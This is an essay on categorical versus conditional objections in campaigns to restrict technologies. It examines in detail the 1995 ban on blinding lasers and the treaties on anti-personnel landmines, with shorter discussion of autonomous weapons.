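# Categorical and Conditional Objections in Campaigns to Restrict Technologies

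## Categorical and conditional objections, and how their costs can be judged

Campaigns to restrict a technology try to persuade governments, firms or international bodies to ban it or limit its use. Since the 1990s, campaigners have sought such limits on landmines, blinding laser weapons, human cloning, heritable changes to human genes, weapons that select their own targets and, most recently, the most capable general-purpose AI systems (frontier AI). Their objections fall into two kinds. A categorical objection is the claim that a technology or use is wrong in itself, so that no improvement in its effects would make it acceptable. A conditional objection is the claim that a technology is unacceptable because of its harms or risks, and would become acceptable if these fell far enough.

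Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them, have drawn both categorical and conditional objections. In *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, the campaigner Mark Gubrud (2012) proposed the dictum "machines shall not decide to kill" as the core of a treaty. This objection is categorical because making the machines more accurate would not answer it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, argued on its website that such weapons would not comply with the laws of war. This objection is conditional because it depends on how the machines perform, and the blog post *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) raises the possibility that a sufficiently advanced machine might fight more lawfully than a soldier does. Philosophers in this debate call such objections contingent.

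A practical way to tell categorical objections from conditional ones is to ask people what would change their minds. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people this about ten possible uses of AI, from telemarketing to teaching. One respondent wrote of an AI schoolteacher that "a human touch is 100% necessary", which sounds categorical. Another objected that AI would lack empathy, a claim about what machines can do that a better machine might disprove. When respondents named a condition for switching sides, it was most often how well the system worked (53.3%). Many objections that people phrase as rules may turn out to be conditional when someone asks what would change their minds.

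A person may think that killing by machine is always a wrong and still permit it where the alternative is much worse. This intermediate position is easily confused with a categorical objection, but it is not one in the strict sense, because large enough benefits would outweigh the wrong.

### Ground, scope and wording

The ground of an objection is the reason given for restricting the technology. Its scope is how much the proposed rule would forbid, from a few uses to all of them. Its wording is the language campaigners use to persuade others, which may be moral or practical. Writers on these campaigns often don't distinguish the three, so "absolutist" can mean someone who objects on principle, someone who wants a total ban, or someone who just sounds outraged.

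The history of weapons treaties shows that ground and scope vary independently. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, recounts three of the four cases below in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). The fourth is Gubrud's dictum.

| | Partial or narrow rule | Total ban |
|---|---|---|
| **Categorical ground** | Blinding people is cruel, so a 1995 protocol forbids lasers designed to blind permanently and leaves other military lasers alone. | Machines must not decide to kill, so a treaty should forbid all weapons that do. |
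| **Conditional ground** | Mines harm civilians, so a 1996 protocol requires fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay live. | Mines harm civilians and restrictions did not stop it, so a 1997 treaty forbids every mine designed for a person to set off. |

A total ban forbids a whole class without exceptions, so much depends on who defines the class. The 1997 treaty bans all anti-personnel mines but leaves anti-vehicle mines lawful. The laser protocol also has no exceptions within its class, but that class covers only a small part of what armies do with lasers, so the protocol is in the left-hand column.

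An objection's wording may not show whether its ground is categorical or conditional. The case against mines was conditional, resting on data about who was losing limbs, yet campaigners made it with photographs of victims and appeals to guilt and shame, as Rosert and Sauer (2020) recount in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*. Someone who thinks that killing by machine violates human dignity has a categorical objection, but can still ask for something that reads like an engineering specification. One example is meaningful human control, the proposed requirement that people keep enough understanding of and influence over each use of force.

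### The legal vocabulary of the weapons cases

Rosert and Sauer trace the ban on mines to the law of war's rule of distinction, and the ban on blinding lasers to its rule against unnecessary suffering. Distinction requires combatants to aim their attacks at military targets and not at civilians. It therefore prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC defines these as weapons that, in normal or expected circumstances of use, cannot be directed at a specific military objective or have effects that cannot be limited as the law requires. The rule against unnecessary suffering forbids injuring combatants more than a military purpose requires.

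Neither rule is categorical in form. An objection based on distinction no longer holds once a weapon can tell its targets apart. The entry in the ICRC's online casebook, *Unnecessary suffering*, describes that rule as an attempt to balance humanity against military necessity, although it sounds more absolute. The humanitarian organisation Diakonia considers the rule's meaning unclear despite the ICRC's attempts to set objective criteria. The laser entry in the table is therefore an imperfect fit, because campaigners called permanent blinding cruel in itself but invoked a legal rule that requires weighing harms against benefits.

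The Martens clause comes closer to providing a categorical ground for objection. Fyodor Martens introduced it in the preamble of the 1899 Hague Convention, and it keeps people under the protection of "the laws of humanity and the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers their case. The ICRC regards it as a customary rule of general application. Campaigners can invoke it without first proving an injury. But the clause doesn't mention any specific weapon, and governments can disagree about what the public conscience requires.

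States negotiated the laser protocol and the 1996 mine rules under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members customarily decide by consensus. Rosert and Sauer point out that the convention does not strictly require this and that members could vote by majority. The custom held in November 2026, when the parties considered autonomous weapons at their Seventh Review Conference. According to *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), from the legal news service Jurist, the coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, nevertheless prevented the 128 parties from opening treaty negotiations. The parties instead gave an expert group two years to draft an instrument and postponed deciding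 whether it would be binding.

Objectors don't have to argue the substance. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) describes states that prevented debate at past CCW meetings on procedural grounds, for instance by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure. When states can do this, an argument can persuade most governments and still produce no treaty, so the number of supporters is a poor guide to how good the argument was.

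### The costs charged to each kind of objection

Critics of categorical objections say they depend on premises that others do not share. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, observe that many people find the idea of machines killing human beings grotesque, but that opponents of these weapons have struggled to explain why being killed by a machine should differ morally from being killed by a human combatant. *Robots and respect* defends a principled objection but concedes that its strongest form requires the reader to regard the robot itself as the killer. If the reader regards the robot as a tool of whoever sent it, the objection rests on an account of respect that is "essentially conventional", and a government with other conventions can reject it.

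Campaigners sometimes try to avoid this difficulty by deriving a weapon's wrongness from the rule of distinction, which every government already accepts. *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016) shows why that is hard. Even anti-personnel mines, which seem impossible to use lawfully, could comply with the rule if they were laid around a fixed installation, in a marked field fenced to keep civilians out. An objection based on a weapon's effects can be countered with any case in which those effects are harmless, even if the objection is worded as an absolute.

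Categorical objections are also said to block partial agreements. Someone who thinks a practice is wrong in itself may be unwilling to sign a rule that permits some of it, because signing looks like consent to the rest. This obstacle is more psychological and tactical than logical, since a campaigner can accept half a ban as a first instalment and say so. The law on mines developed in stages, with restrictions in 1980, tighter ones in 1996 and a ban in 1997, although the objection to mines was conditional throughout.

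The need for a sharp definition is a real problem, but it comes from a ban's broad scope rather than from the categorical objection that critics blame. A rule that forbids a whole class of technology must define that class, whatever the reason for the rule. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists clear lines among the conditions under which arms control tends to succeed. It concludes that broad bans on AI are unlikely to work because the technology has so many uses, though prohibitions on particular military applications might. Rosert and Sauer find the same problem with autonomy in weapons. Operators can switch it on, off or partly on, and an autonomous weapon may look exactly like a remotely operated one from the outside. A categorical objection with a narrow scope would avoid most of these difficulties.

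The main criticism of conditional objections is that they lapse after a technical fix, an improvement that removes the harm on which the objection rests. Rosert and Sauer make this criticism of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The campaign stressed that machines could not tell civilians from combatants, and better technology might make that argument obsolete. They advised the campaign to argue from human dignity instead, but some governments never held the premise behind that argument.

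Conditional objections also need evidence of harm, and there may be none before a technology is in use. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer noted that campaigners against autonomous weapons had neither images of victims nor data showing a global crisis. This is a problem for campaigners because the ICRC counts bans adopted before a weapon reached the battlefield among the most successful, partly because no army had to give anything up. Forecasts can sometimes take the place of casualties, however, as with blinding weapons, whose harm was clear without a war in which many soldiers were blinded.

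Finally, a conditional objection invites exceptions, since for almost any harm someone can describe a version of the technology that avoids it. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which forbids weapons that scatter smaller explosives over an area, does not cover a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each detects and engages a single target and can destroy and deactivate itself. Such an exception is a loophole if these features don't work in the field. If they do work, the boundary is correct and a conditional objector has no reason of principle to oppose it.

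### A worked comparison

How much these drawbacks matter depends on quantities that campaigners seldom write down. The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a total ban is worth 1 for each year it is in force and has a 0.2 chance of adoption, while a partial rule is worth 0.4 a year and has a 0.7 chance. Multiplying value by chance gives 0.20 for the ban and 0.28 for the partial rule, so the partial rule has the higher expected value.

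If the ban has a 2% chance of lapsing each year, its expected life is 1/0.02, or 50 years. If the partial rule has a 5% chance, perhaps because technical fixes keep weakening the case for it, its expected life is 20 years. The expected totals are then 0.20 × 50 = 10 for the ban and 0.28 × 20 = 5.6 for the partial rule, which reverses the earlier order. To match the ban, the partial rule would have to last nearly 36 years on average, a lapse rate of about 2.8% a year.

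However, the ban's expected total, added up year by year, overtakes the partial rule's only in the 27th year. On these numbers, someone who cares mainly about the next decade, as people worried about a fast-moving technology may, should still prefer the partial rule.

The calculation also assumes that a campaign gets only one attempt. If campaigners who fail to win the ban can fall back on the partial rule at the same odds, the annual figure for trying the ban first rises to 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.28, or about 0.42, well above 0.28. If categorical objections block partial agreements, as critics charge, they in effect remove this fallback, which on these figures would be the largest loss on the list. The options in the example differ only in scope. The grounds for an objection matter through their effect on the odds. A categorical argument might make adoption less likely and make whatever states adopt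 last longer, or it might do neither.

### Four measures of success

Three of the quantities in the example can also be used to judge a real campaign. Adoption is whether any rule was made. Breadth is how much of the technology or its use the rule covers. Survival under pressure is whether the rule holds when a war, a rival or a profitable use gives someone a motive to break it or withdraw from it.

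The arithmetic leaves out whether the states or firms able to build or use the technology on a large scale accept the restriction. A treaty among countries that don't intend to acquire a weapon scores well on adoption but may change nothing. Formal membership is an imperfect sign of acceptance, however, because a campaign can also create stigma, a shared disapproval that discourages use even by those not legally bound. China, India and Russia stayed out of the negotiations that produced the mine ban, but Rosert and Sauer still credited the treaty in 2020 with influencing governments that had never joined.

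Doing better on one measure can mean doing worse on another. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so a rule adopted there almost has to be acceptable to the major powers, which can insist on a narrower rule in return. Negotiators who leave the CCW can get a broad rule sooner, but without the major military powers. Anyone who judges that an argument "worked" should therefore specify the measure.

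### What a handful of cases can show

Even when the measures are settled, it is hard to show that an argument caused a campaign's outcome. Rosert and Sauer compare three campaigns on the framing of the issue, the actors involved and the institution in which they negotiated. They acknowledge that their method cannot show which of these components matter most or which combinations are sufficient. Any comparison of a few campaigns has a similar problem. For example, five factors that are each either present or absent, such as a categorical ground, a champion state, visible victims, low military value and a favourable forum, can combine in 32 ways, and five campaigns cover at most five of these combinations. Two campaigns that differ in argument and outcome nearly always differ in several other ways that could explain the outcome equally well.

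The comparison also suffers from selection bias. Its two finished campaigns, against mines and blinding lasers, both won, and a feature they share may have been just as common among failed campaigns that nobody studied. Campaigners also fit their arguments to the technology. They call an injury cruel when it is visibly cruel, and they present hospital data when hospitals are treating many victims. A technology that is easy to condemn in a particular way may also be easy to ban, and the ban will then seem to result from the argument when it resulted from the nature of the technology.

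Single cases are more useful for refuting general claims, since one success without a supposedly necessary condition shows that it isn't necessary. The laser ban shows that a prohibition can be won without a mass public campaign. The ICRC worked toward the ban largely through meetings of experts and did not try to shame governments in public.

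## Blinding lasers: a narrow ban on a cruel injury

Armies use lasers to measure distances, mark targets and guide munitions. A laser pointed at someone's face can also destroy their sight, and by the 1980s several governments were researching weapons designed to do this. In October 1995, the parties to the CCW banned such weapons by adopting an additional treaty, Protocol IV.

Rosert and Sauer note that diplomats had first discussed such lasers in the 1970s as one of several "future weapons", which made them seem less urgent than napalm. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue again in 1986 at the International Conference of the Red Cross. Their draft resolution would have declared the use of laser weapons against people illegal because it causes unnecessary suffering. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, the ICRC lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls that a few states with an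 interest in the weapons opposed this wording, and most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction. The conference instead appealed to governments to take care when developing new weapons.

The ICRC then held four meetings of experts. In 1989 they considered whether anyone was likely to manufacture blinding lasers on any scale, and in mid-1990 they studied the technology and its effects on the eye. In November 1990 experts compared blindness with other war injuries. Thirty-seven officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity, and six of the scientists met for the last meeting in April 1991. The participants disagreed about whether existing law prohibited blinding by laser, but the vast majority wanted a specific rule and suggested a new CCW protocol.

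The opportunity for a laser ban came in 1993, when France requested a conference to review the convention. The conference was meant to tighten the rules on landmines, but Doswald-Beck credits persistent Swedish pressure with keeping a laser protocol possible.

### The injury, and whether it is better than death

Lasers are dangerous to the eye because the cornea and lens focus light with a wavelength between roughly 400 and 1,400 nanometres onto a small point on the retina, making it about 100,000 times more intense. The burn immediately kills that part of the retina. A very short pulse can also rupture blood vessels and fill the eye with blood. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), published just before the review conference, reported that no treatment could reverse the damage. Soldiers could not dodge the beam, and goggles blocked only the wavelengths their makers had anticipated.

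The experts compared laser blindness with the injuries other weapons cause. In the wars they examined, about 10% of casualties were permanently incapacitated and 60% recovered completely, whereas blindness from a laser would normally be permanent. Sight supplies 80% to 90% of a person's sensory stimulation, and a military psychiatrist at the meetings said eye injuries were the most dreaded on the battlefield.

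Most of this evidence came from medicine and accidents, because there were few battlefield cases. One was an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War who was looking through a rangefinder when he saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker and lost the sight of his left eye. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reports that the ICRC counted him among the first known victims. There was therefore strong evidence of how lasers injure the eye, but much weaker evidence of how many people would lose their sight in a war. Medical experts estimated in 1990 that lasers would damage the sight of 25% to 50% of soldiers without eye protection, but no war had tested that figure.

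Opponents of a ban replied that it is better to be blind than dead. The US Air Force had funded research on damaging eyes at a distance and, according to Drollette (2014), justified it by saying that blinding people was no worse than burning them with napalm or blowing them up. US Army lawyers argued more carefully in 1994 that a soldier within range of a laser would also be within range of lawful weapons that could kill, so a weapon that only blinded did not cause unnecessary suffering.

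Human Rights Watch answered that lasers would not replace bullets. Attackers cannot tell from a distance whether an opponent has lost his sight, so they would probably shoot as well, and a blinded soldier is easier to kill. The result might be as many deaths and many more blind survivors. This is a prediction about tactics, and it would be wrong about any laser that troops used instead of gunfire.

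A second answer depends less on tactics. The law allows an army to put enemy soldiers out of action for the duration of a conflict, but it does not follow that the army may disable them for life. Permanent disability is the intended result of a blinding laser, whereas bullets cause it in a minority of the people they wound.

### A categorical claim with conditional support

Human Rights Watch argued for a ban on the grounds that the suffering outweighed the military need and that the public would find intentional blinding repugnant. The first argument was conditional, because a more useful laser would have weakened it. Human Rights Watch had concluded from interviews with people in the American laser programmes that the weapons had very limited military use. The second argument, an appeal to public conscience, was closer to categorical, because Human Rights Watch said that the Martens clause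 justified a ban even if blinding somehow passed the test of unnecessary suffering.

The ICRC's campaign also combined categorical and conditional objections. Its 1994 brochure showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War on the cover and appealed to the conscience of humanity. The ICRC also told governments that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and would spread quickly. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a later memorandum on the negotiations, says this warning helped convince armed forces they would be better off if nobody had the weapon. A government could accept that reasoning without believing blinding is wrong in itself.

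The objection to the injury was therefore categorical, with conditional arguments to win over governments that did not share the premise. It was also hard to answer with a technical fix. Engineers can make a mine that switches itself off after a month and still works until then, but they can't remove the harm from a weapon meant to blind without removing its purpose. They can instead build a laser that dazzles for a few seconds, which is a different weapon. They can also describe a blinding laser as a device for attacking binoculars and gun sights, and this option mattered more in 1995.

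### The weapons of 1995 and the American reversal

In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered a "portable laser disturber", the ZM-87, at an arms fair in the Philippines. Its sales leaflet said that one of its main applications was "to injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy combatants. According to the specifications, it could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres, and an eye looking through a sight with sevenfold magnification at up to five. It weighed about 33 kilograms with its tripod.

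The United States had a rifle-mounted system, the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS). The Pentagon said it was for finding and disabling enemy optical equipment, but the US Army said it could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. In May, Human Rights Watch (1995) published details of ten American programmes, five of them active. Doswald-Beck thinks these disclosures and the Chinese leaflet helped the campaign for a ban, because ministries that had assumed such weapons were decades away could now see them on sale.

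The American government had been the main obstacle. In January 1995 its delegation was the only one to oppose any protocol. According to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, the delegate Michael Matheson argued that the difficulties for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits". Three members of Congress wrote to the administration in favour of a ban, and by July a similar letter had 51 congressional signatures. The Human Rights Watch report, the press coverage and further contacts by the ICRC then prompted a high-level Pentagon review.

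On 1 September Defense Secretary William Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations to ban their use. The day before, the Army had awarded a $16.8 million contract that included fifty LCMS units. Human Rights Watch suspected that the new policy was drafted to protect all the Pentagon's existing programmes, because the Pentagon could say that each one targeted equipment.

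That suspicion proved wrong about the LCMS. On 5 October, eight days before the conference adopted the Protocol, the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop the programme. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare* quotes a source who blames the cancellation on the public stigma of laser weapons. But Perry had found little support among senior officers for blinding as a method of warfare, and one of his officials said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. The stigma probably did more damage because few officers were prepared to defend the programme.

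### Banning the method or banning the weapon

Once the United States accepted a protocol, negotiators still disagreed about what it should forbid. In 1994 the ICRC had proposed the sentence "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited", which would have covered blinding by any means. Several governments would accept a ban only if it named lasers. The chairman's draft therefore had two prohibitions, one on using laser beams to blind people as a method of warfare and the other on weapons "primarily designed" to blind. If a soldier deliberately turned an ordinary laser rangefinder on someone's eyes, only the first prohibition would apply, because the rangefinder wasn't designed to blind.

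Britain and the United States objected to the rule against blinding as a method of warfare because they feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder would face war crimes charges. Britain said it would have to restrict its normal use of lasers, which would make other weapons less accurate. The United States also objected to the phrase "method of warfare", which had caused it difficulty under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Germany replied that delegates should worry about the victims of blinding rather than potential war criminals. It offered a compromise that forbade ordering soldiers to blind people, but China found this too weak, since a soldier might blind someone on his own initiative.

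Most states would have accepted the broader rule, according to Doswald-Beck. On the evening of 3 October, a few of the states most concerned met informally and replaced it with a duty to take precautions. They then presented the text as the only one possible. Because decisions required consensus and only four half-days were set aside for lasers, the practical alternative was no protocol. Fifteen states said they would have liked a stricter protocol.

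Rosert and Sauer conclude that the United States prevailed. It did on the main point, but the other side won some concessions, and several states declared before the Protocol's adoption that they would still read it as banning blinding as a method of warfare.

### The four articles

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The delegates disagreed about the word "specifically", which France took to mean "exclusively". On that reading, a weapon built to attack both eyes and gun sights would have been lawful. The ICRC pressed the delegates to clarify the wording, so the final text covers weapons designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

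The article protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. A weapon designed solely to blind people looking through binoculars therefore seems to fall outside it. Article 1 also forbids transferring the banned weapons to anyone, a provision Austria had argued for. Ten states wanted to prohibit production too, but four states objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them.

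Article 2 is what remains of the rule on blinding as a method of warfare. It requires states to take "all feasible precautions" to avoid permanently blinding people with any laser system, including by training their forces. As Britain and the United States had wanted, the duty falls on the state, not the individual soldier. Some delegates said informally that precautions could include switching to eye-safe rangefinders.

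Article 3 excludes blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use, including use against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck accepts this exception for a camera or electronic sensor, where the beam might hit a bystander. She rejects it for binoculars because a laser leaves them intact and blinds the person holding them, which she considers a deliberate injury. Her reading is persuasive, but the article doesn't state it explicitly, and the European Parliament complained in November 1995 of loopholes for lasers that target optical systems.

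Article 4 defines permanent blindness as irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision that is seriously disabling, with no prospect of recovery. It equates serious disability with a visual acuity below 20/200 on the Snellen scale, measured using both eyes. Someone with 20/200 vision can see at 20 feet only what a person with normal sight sees at 200 feet. The United States had proposed a stricter threshold of 20/400.

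John Marshall, a specialist in laser injuries whom the ICRC brought to Vienna, told delegates that the scale suited cataracts, which blur vision, but not lasers, which destroy parts of the retina. Some delegations insisted on a number so that they could establish whether a violation had occurred. Under the chosen measure, the American soldier who lost the sight of one eye in the Gulf War would not count as blind if his other eye still saw normally. The definition also makes the ban partly dependent on technology, since a reliable cure for retinal burns would take those injuries outside it.

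### Dazzlers and recent incidents

The Protocol took effect on 30 July 1998, and a United Nations treaty record lists 109 parties. In a press release reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), the ICRC called blinding lasers the first weapon since 1868 that governments had outlawed before it was deployed on the battlefield. That is broadly right for purpose-built weapons, but American military intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, possibly because troops had aimed rangefinders at people.

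Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 that nobody had produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict, and that stigma might be part of the reason. But that December, the Chinese military newspaper PLA Daily reported that China was updating "home-made blinding laser weapons." The phrase may refer to weapons that blind temporarily, which the Protocol does not forbid.

Lasers for temporary blinding are known as dazzlers. Britain put an early model on warships in the 1980s and later withdrew it. Any laser able to dazzle at one distance will cause permanent damage at a shorter one. Two specialists cited by Human Rights Watch in 1995 said that dazzling someone in daylight without lasting harm was almost impossible. By 1998 the organisation saw "an explosion" of American dazzler programmes and warned in *HRW questions US laser programs* (1998) that they might prove to be "blinding laser weapons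 in disguise". Under Article 1, legality depends on what the designers intended, so a dazzler can be lawful even if it blinds someone who stands too close. Protection from such injuries then depends mostly on the duty of precaution.

Several governments have since complained of lasers aimed at their crews. In 2023 the Philippine Coast Guard accused a Chinese vessel of blinding crew members with a laser, according to Radio Free Asia's *Philippine Coast Guard says Chinese vessel blinded crew with laser* (2023). In July 2025 Germany summoned China's ambassador, saying a Chinese warship had aimed a laser at a German aircraft over the Red Sea, according to *Germany says China laser targeted aircraft during EU mission* (Burke, 2025). That November the Russian ship Yantar directed lasers at British pilots tracking it north of Scotland. The Royal Navy (2025) called this "a reckless and dangerous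 act", a description that does not allege a breach of the Protocol.

Such an accusation would be hard to sustain. The Aviationist's *Russian Spy Ship Yantar Points Laser at RAF P-8 Poseidon* (2025) notes that the type of laser is unknown, and the ban on use depends on what the laser was designed to do. Austria also proposed in 1995 that the Protocol apply in peacetime as well as war, but the delegates agreed only on international and internal armed conflicts. The rules on use that they intended therefore don't cover encounters between countries that are not at war with each other.

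The duty of precaution will soon cover many more lasers. The Pentagon wants to field high-energy lasers at scale within three years. *The Pentagon wants to field laser weapons at scale within 3 years* (Keller, 2026) links this push to waves of Iranian drone attacks. In September 2026 the US Navy's top officer ordered faster delivery of such weapons to sailors (Ceder, 2026, *Faster fielding of laser weapons key to future fights*). A laser that burns through a drone is not a blinding weapon under Article 1. But even a diffuse reflection from a laser of the most powerful class can be unsafe to look at, so navies will have to decide which precautions are feasible when people are nearby.

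## Anti-personnel landmines: a total ban built on evidence of harm

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge that goes off when someone steps on it, touches it or comes close. Armies lay mines to slow an attack, guard a position or steer enemy troops into gunfire. A basic mine costs a few dollars and can stay live for decades after a war ends. Unlike campaigners against blinding lasers, who had few victims to point to, campaigners against mines could count the people who had lost limbs.

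The two international agreements on anti-personnel landmines, the CCW's Protocol II of 1980 (amended in 1996) and the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, both remain in force. Many states belong to both, so the war in Ukraine has strained both.

### The conditional rule

The 1980 protocol forbade armies to direct mines at civilians or use them indiscriminately. It also required them to record the minefields they planned in advance, and it restricted scattering mines from aircraft or artillery. But the protocol covered wars between states, while many of the people who lost limbs to mines in the 1980s were living through civil wars, as in Angola and Cambodia. It also set no general limit on how long a mine could stay live.

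The conference that adopted the laser ban in October 1995 failed to agree on mines, and the parties adopted an amended protocol on them in Geneva the following May. The protocol applies to civil wars too, and it requires whoever lays mines to clear them once the fighting stops. Each standard in its technical annex addresses a particular harm.

Plastic mines are hard to find with metal detectors, so every anti-personnel mine must now give a signal at least as strong as that of eight grams of iron in a single piece. Because mines outlast wars, an army that scatters them from a distance, or lays them outside a fenced, marked and guarded area, must use mines that destroy themselves, and at least 90% must do so within 30 days. Each of these mines must also have a back-up called self-deactivation, usually a battery that runs down and leaves the fuse without power. Together, the two features must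 leave no more than one mine in 1,000 working 120 days after the army lays them.

Suppose an army scatters 100,000 mines that meet this standard. Up to 10,000 could still be intact after 30 days, and up to 100 of those could still explode underfoot after 120 days. Deminers can't tell which ones by looking, so they have to treat every intact mine as live.

The protocol writes a conditional objection into law. It requires a technical fix for each harm and allows armies that apply the fixes to keep using mines. It does not restrict production or stockpiling, and mines inside a guarded fence do not need a self-destruct timer. Governments could also postpone the detectability and self-destruction standards for nine years after the protocol took effect in 1998.

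### From hospital records to a total ban

Much of the early evidence came from surgeons. In a 1991 article in the *British Medical Journal*, Robin Coupland and Adriaan Korver analysed the records of 757 mine patients from two hospitals for the war-wounded and described three patterns of injury. People who stood on a buried mine usually lost a foot or leg, and their treatment used the most blood and operating time. Fragments from a mine that someone else had triggered caused scattered wounds, often to the head, chest or abdomen. People who picked up a mine suffered severe injuries to the hands and face. The records gave campaigners figures for the harm to each victim and the burden on hospitals with little blood to spare.

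Six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in 1992, and survivors became some of its best-known advocates. Tun Channareth, who had lost both legs to a mine while fighting as a soldier in Cambodia, helped accept the campaign's Nobel Peace Prize in 1997. The estimates campaigners used were less reliable than the survivors' testimony. In 1994 the US State Department estimated that 80 to 110 million mines were in the ground, and four years later it cut the estimate to 60 to 70 million. The correction did little damage to the campaign's argument, because that argument depended on the people mines were injuring and not on the number of mines still buried.

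The ICRC set out to show that mines were of little military use as well as harmful, because harm alone does not justify a total ban. Armies also use bombs and artillery that kill far more people. The ICRC commissioned Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier, to write *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* (1996). Blagden examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome. They could help a disciplined army that marked its minefields, watched them and covered them with fire, but armies under pressure rarely managed this, and mines often injured the side that had laid them. Dozens of serving and retired officers endorsed the conclusions. In April 1996 fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led coalition forces in the Gulf War, told President Clinton in a newspaper advertisement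 that a ban would be militarily responsible.

Blagden's test for mines was demanding, since few weapons of any kind decide wars. A mine that delays an attack by an hour may still save lives on the defending side, and he did not show otherwise. But he only had to show that the value of mines was small compared with the harm, not that they were useless.

The case for a total ban rested on three factual claims: landmines did severe harm, they had little military value, and partial rules did not work in practice. The case fails if any use that a narrower rule would permit is worth the risk, and governments can reopen the question by disputing any of the three claims. The governments that left the treaty in 2025 disputed the claim about military value, and the United States has long disputed the claim that partial rules do not work.

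The political scientist Richard Price explained the campaign's success differently in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998). He described how campaigners spread information about the victims, built a network that reached into governments, and tied mines to norms that states already accepted, above all the protection of civilians. He called this last technique grafting. Campaigners also reversed the burden of proof. Military planners had treated mines as ordinary equipment that needed no justification, but now officials had to explain in public why they kept them. Price's account fits the role of the ICRC study well, because its credible finding that mines had low military value left many governments with little argument for keeping them.

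### "Never under any circumstances"

Canada invited governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa in October 1996. At the end of the meeting its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked them to come back by December 1997 to sign a treaty. Austria wrote the drafts. In Bonn in April 1997 governments argued over whether the treaty needed strict verification or, as a humanitarian agreement, could do without it. The final negotiations took place in Oslo that September under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, so no single government could block the text as it could in the CCW.

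Article 1 of the treaty, as published by the UN's mine action service (UNMAS), commits each party "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. Parties have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, although they can ask for more time to clear. According to an ICRC guide to the treaty, Article 19 rules out reservations, which would let a government join while exempting itself from parts of the treaty, and Article 20 lets a state withdraw if it explains its reasons in full. The withdrawal takes effect after six months, unless the state is at war at that point, in which case it stays bound until the war is over.

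The banned class is narrower than this language suggests. It excludes charges that a soldier fires by remote control and anti-vehicle mines, even those with a device that explodes if someone tampers with the mine. States may also keep a small number of banned mines for training deminers.

| | Amended Protocol II (1996) | Mine Ban Treaty (1997) |
|---|---|---|
| **Use of anti-personnel mines** | Lawful if the mines are detectable and either fenced and guarded or self-destructing | Forbidden |
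| **Production and stockpiling** | Lawful | Forbidden |
| **Notice for withdrawal** | One year, or the end of the war if later | Six months, or the end of the war if later |
| **United States, Russia, China, India** | All are parties | None is a party |

### Why campaigners refused the smart mine

The United States avoided the Ottawa negotiations until the last round, in Oslo, where it asked for changes that would have let it sign. These included an exception for South Korea and permission to keep the self-destructing anti-personnel mines that it packs with anti-tank mines. It also wanted a delay of up to nine years and a right to withdraw in wartime. According to the Arms Control Association, states that favoured the ban "overwhelmingly rejected" these amendments.

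Much of the resistance came from African states, which made up about a third of the participants and, the Acronym Institute recounts, insisted on an unambiguous and immediate ban. Several had some of the worst minefields in the world. An exemption for self-destructing mines would have let rich armies keep expensive models while poorer armies gave up cheap ones, and an exemption for Korea would have encouraged other governments to seek exemptions for their own borders.

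Campaigners also doubted that the timers worked. *Understanding Landmines*, a briefing by the Quaker lobbying group FCNL, reports that American forces laid 117,634 anti-personnel mines in Iraq and Kuwait in 1991. It adds that US government auditors later found that self-destructing mines had failed 150 times as often as the Pentagon had reported.

The Pentagon has since said, in answers reproduced by Army Recognition, that each of its mines has a six-in-a-million chance of staying active beyond its set period. If that figure were also 150 times too low, 900 mines in a million would remain active, just within the protocol's limit of one in 1,000. Better engineering may therefore have resolved much of the objection that mines outlast wars, at least for armies that buy good mines and maintain them.

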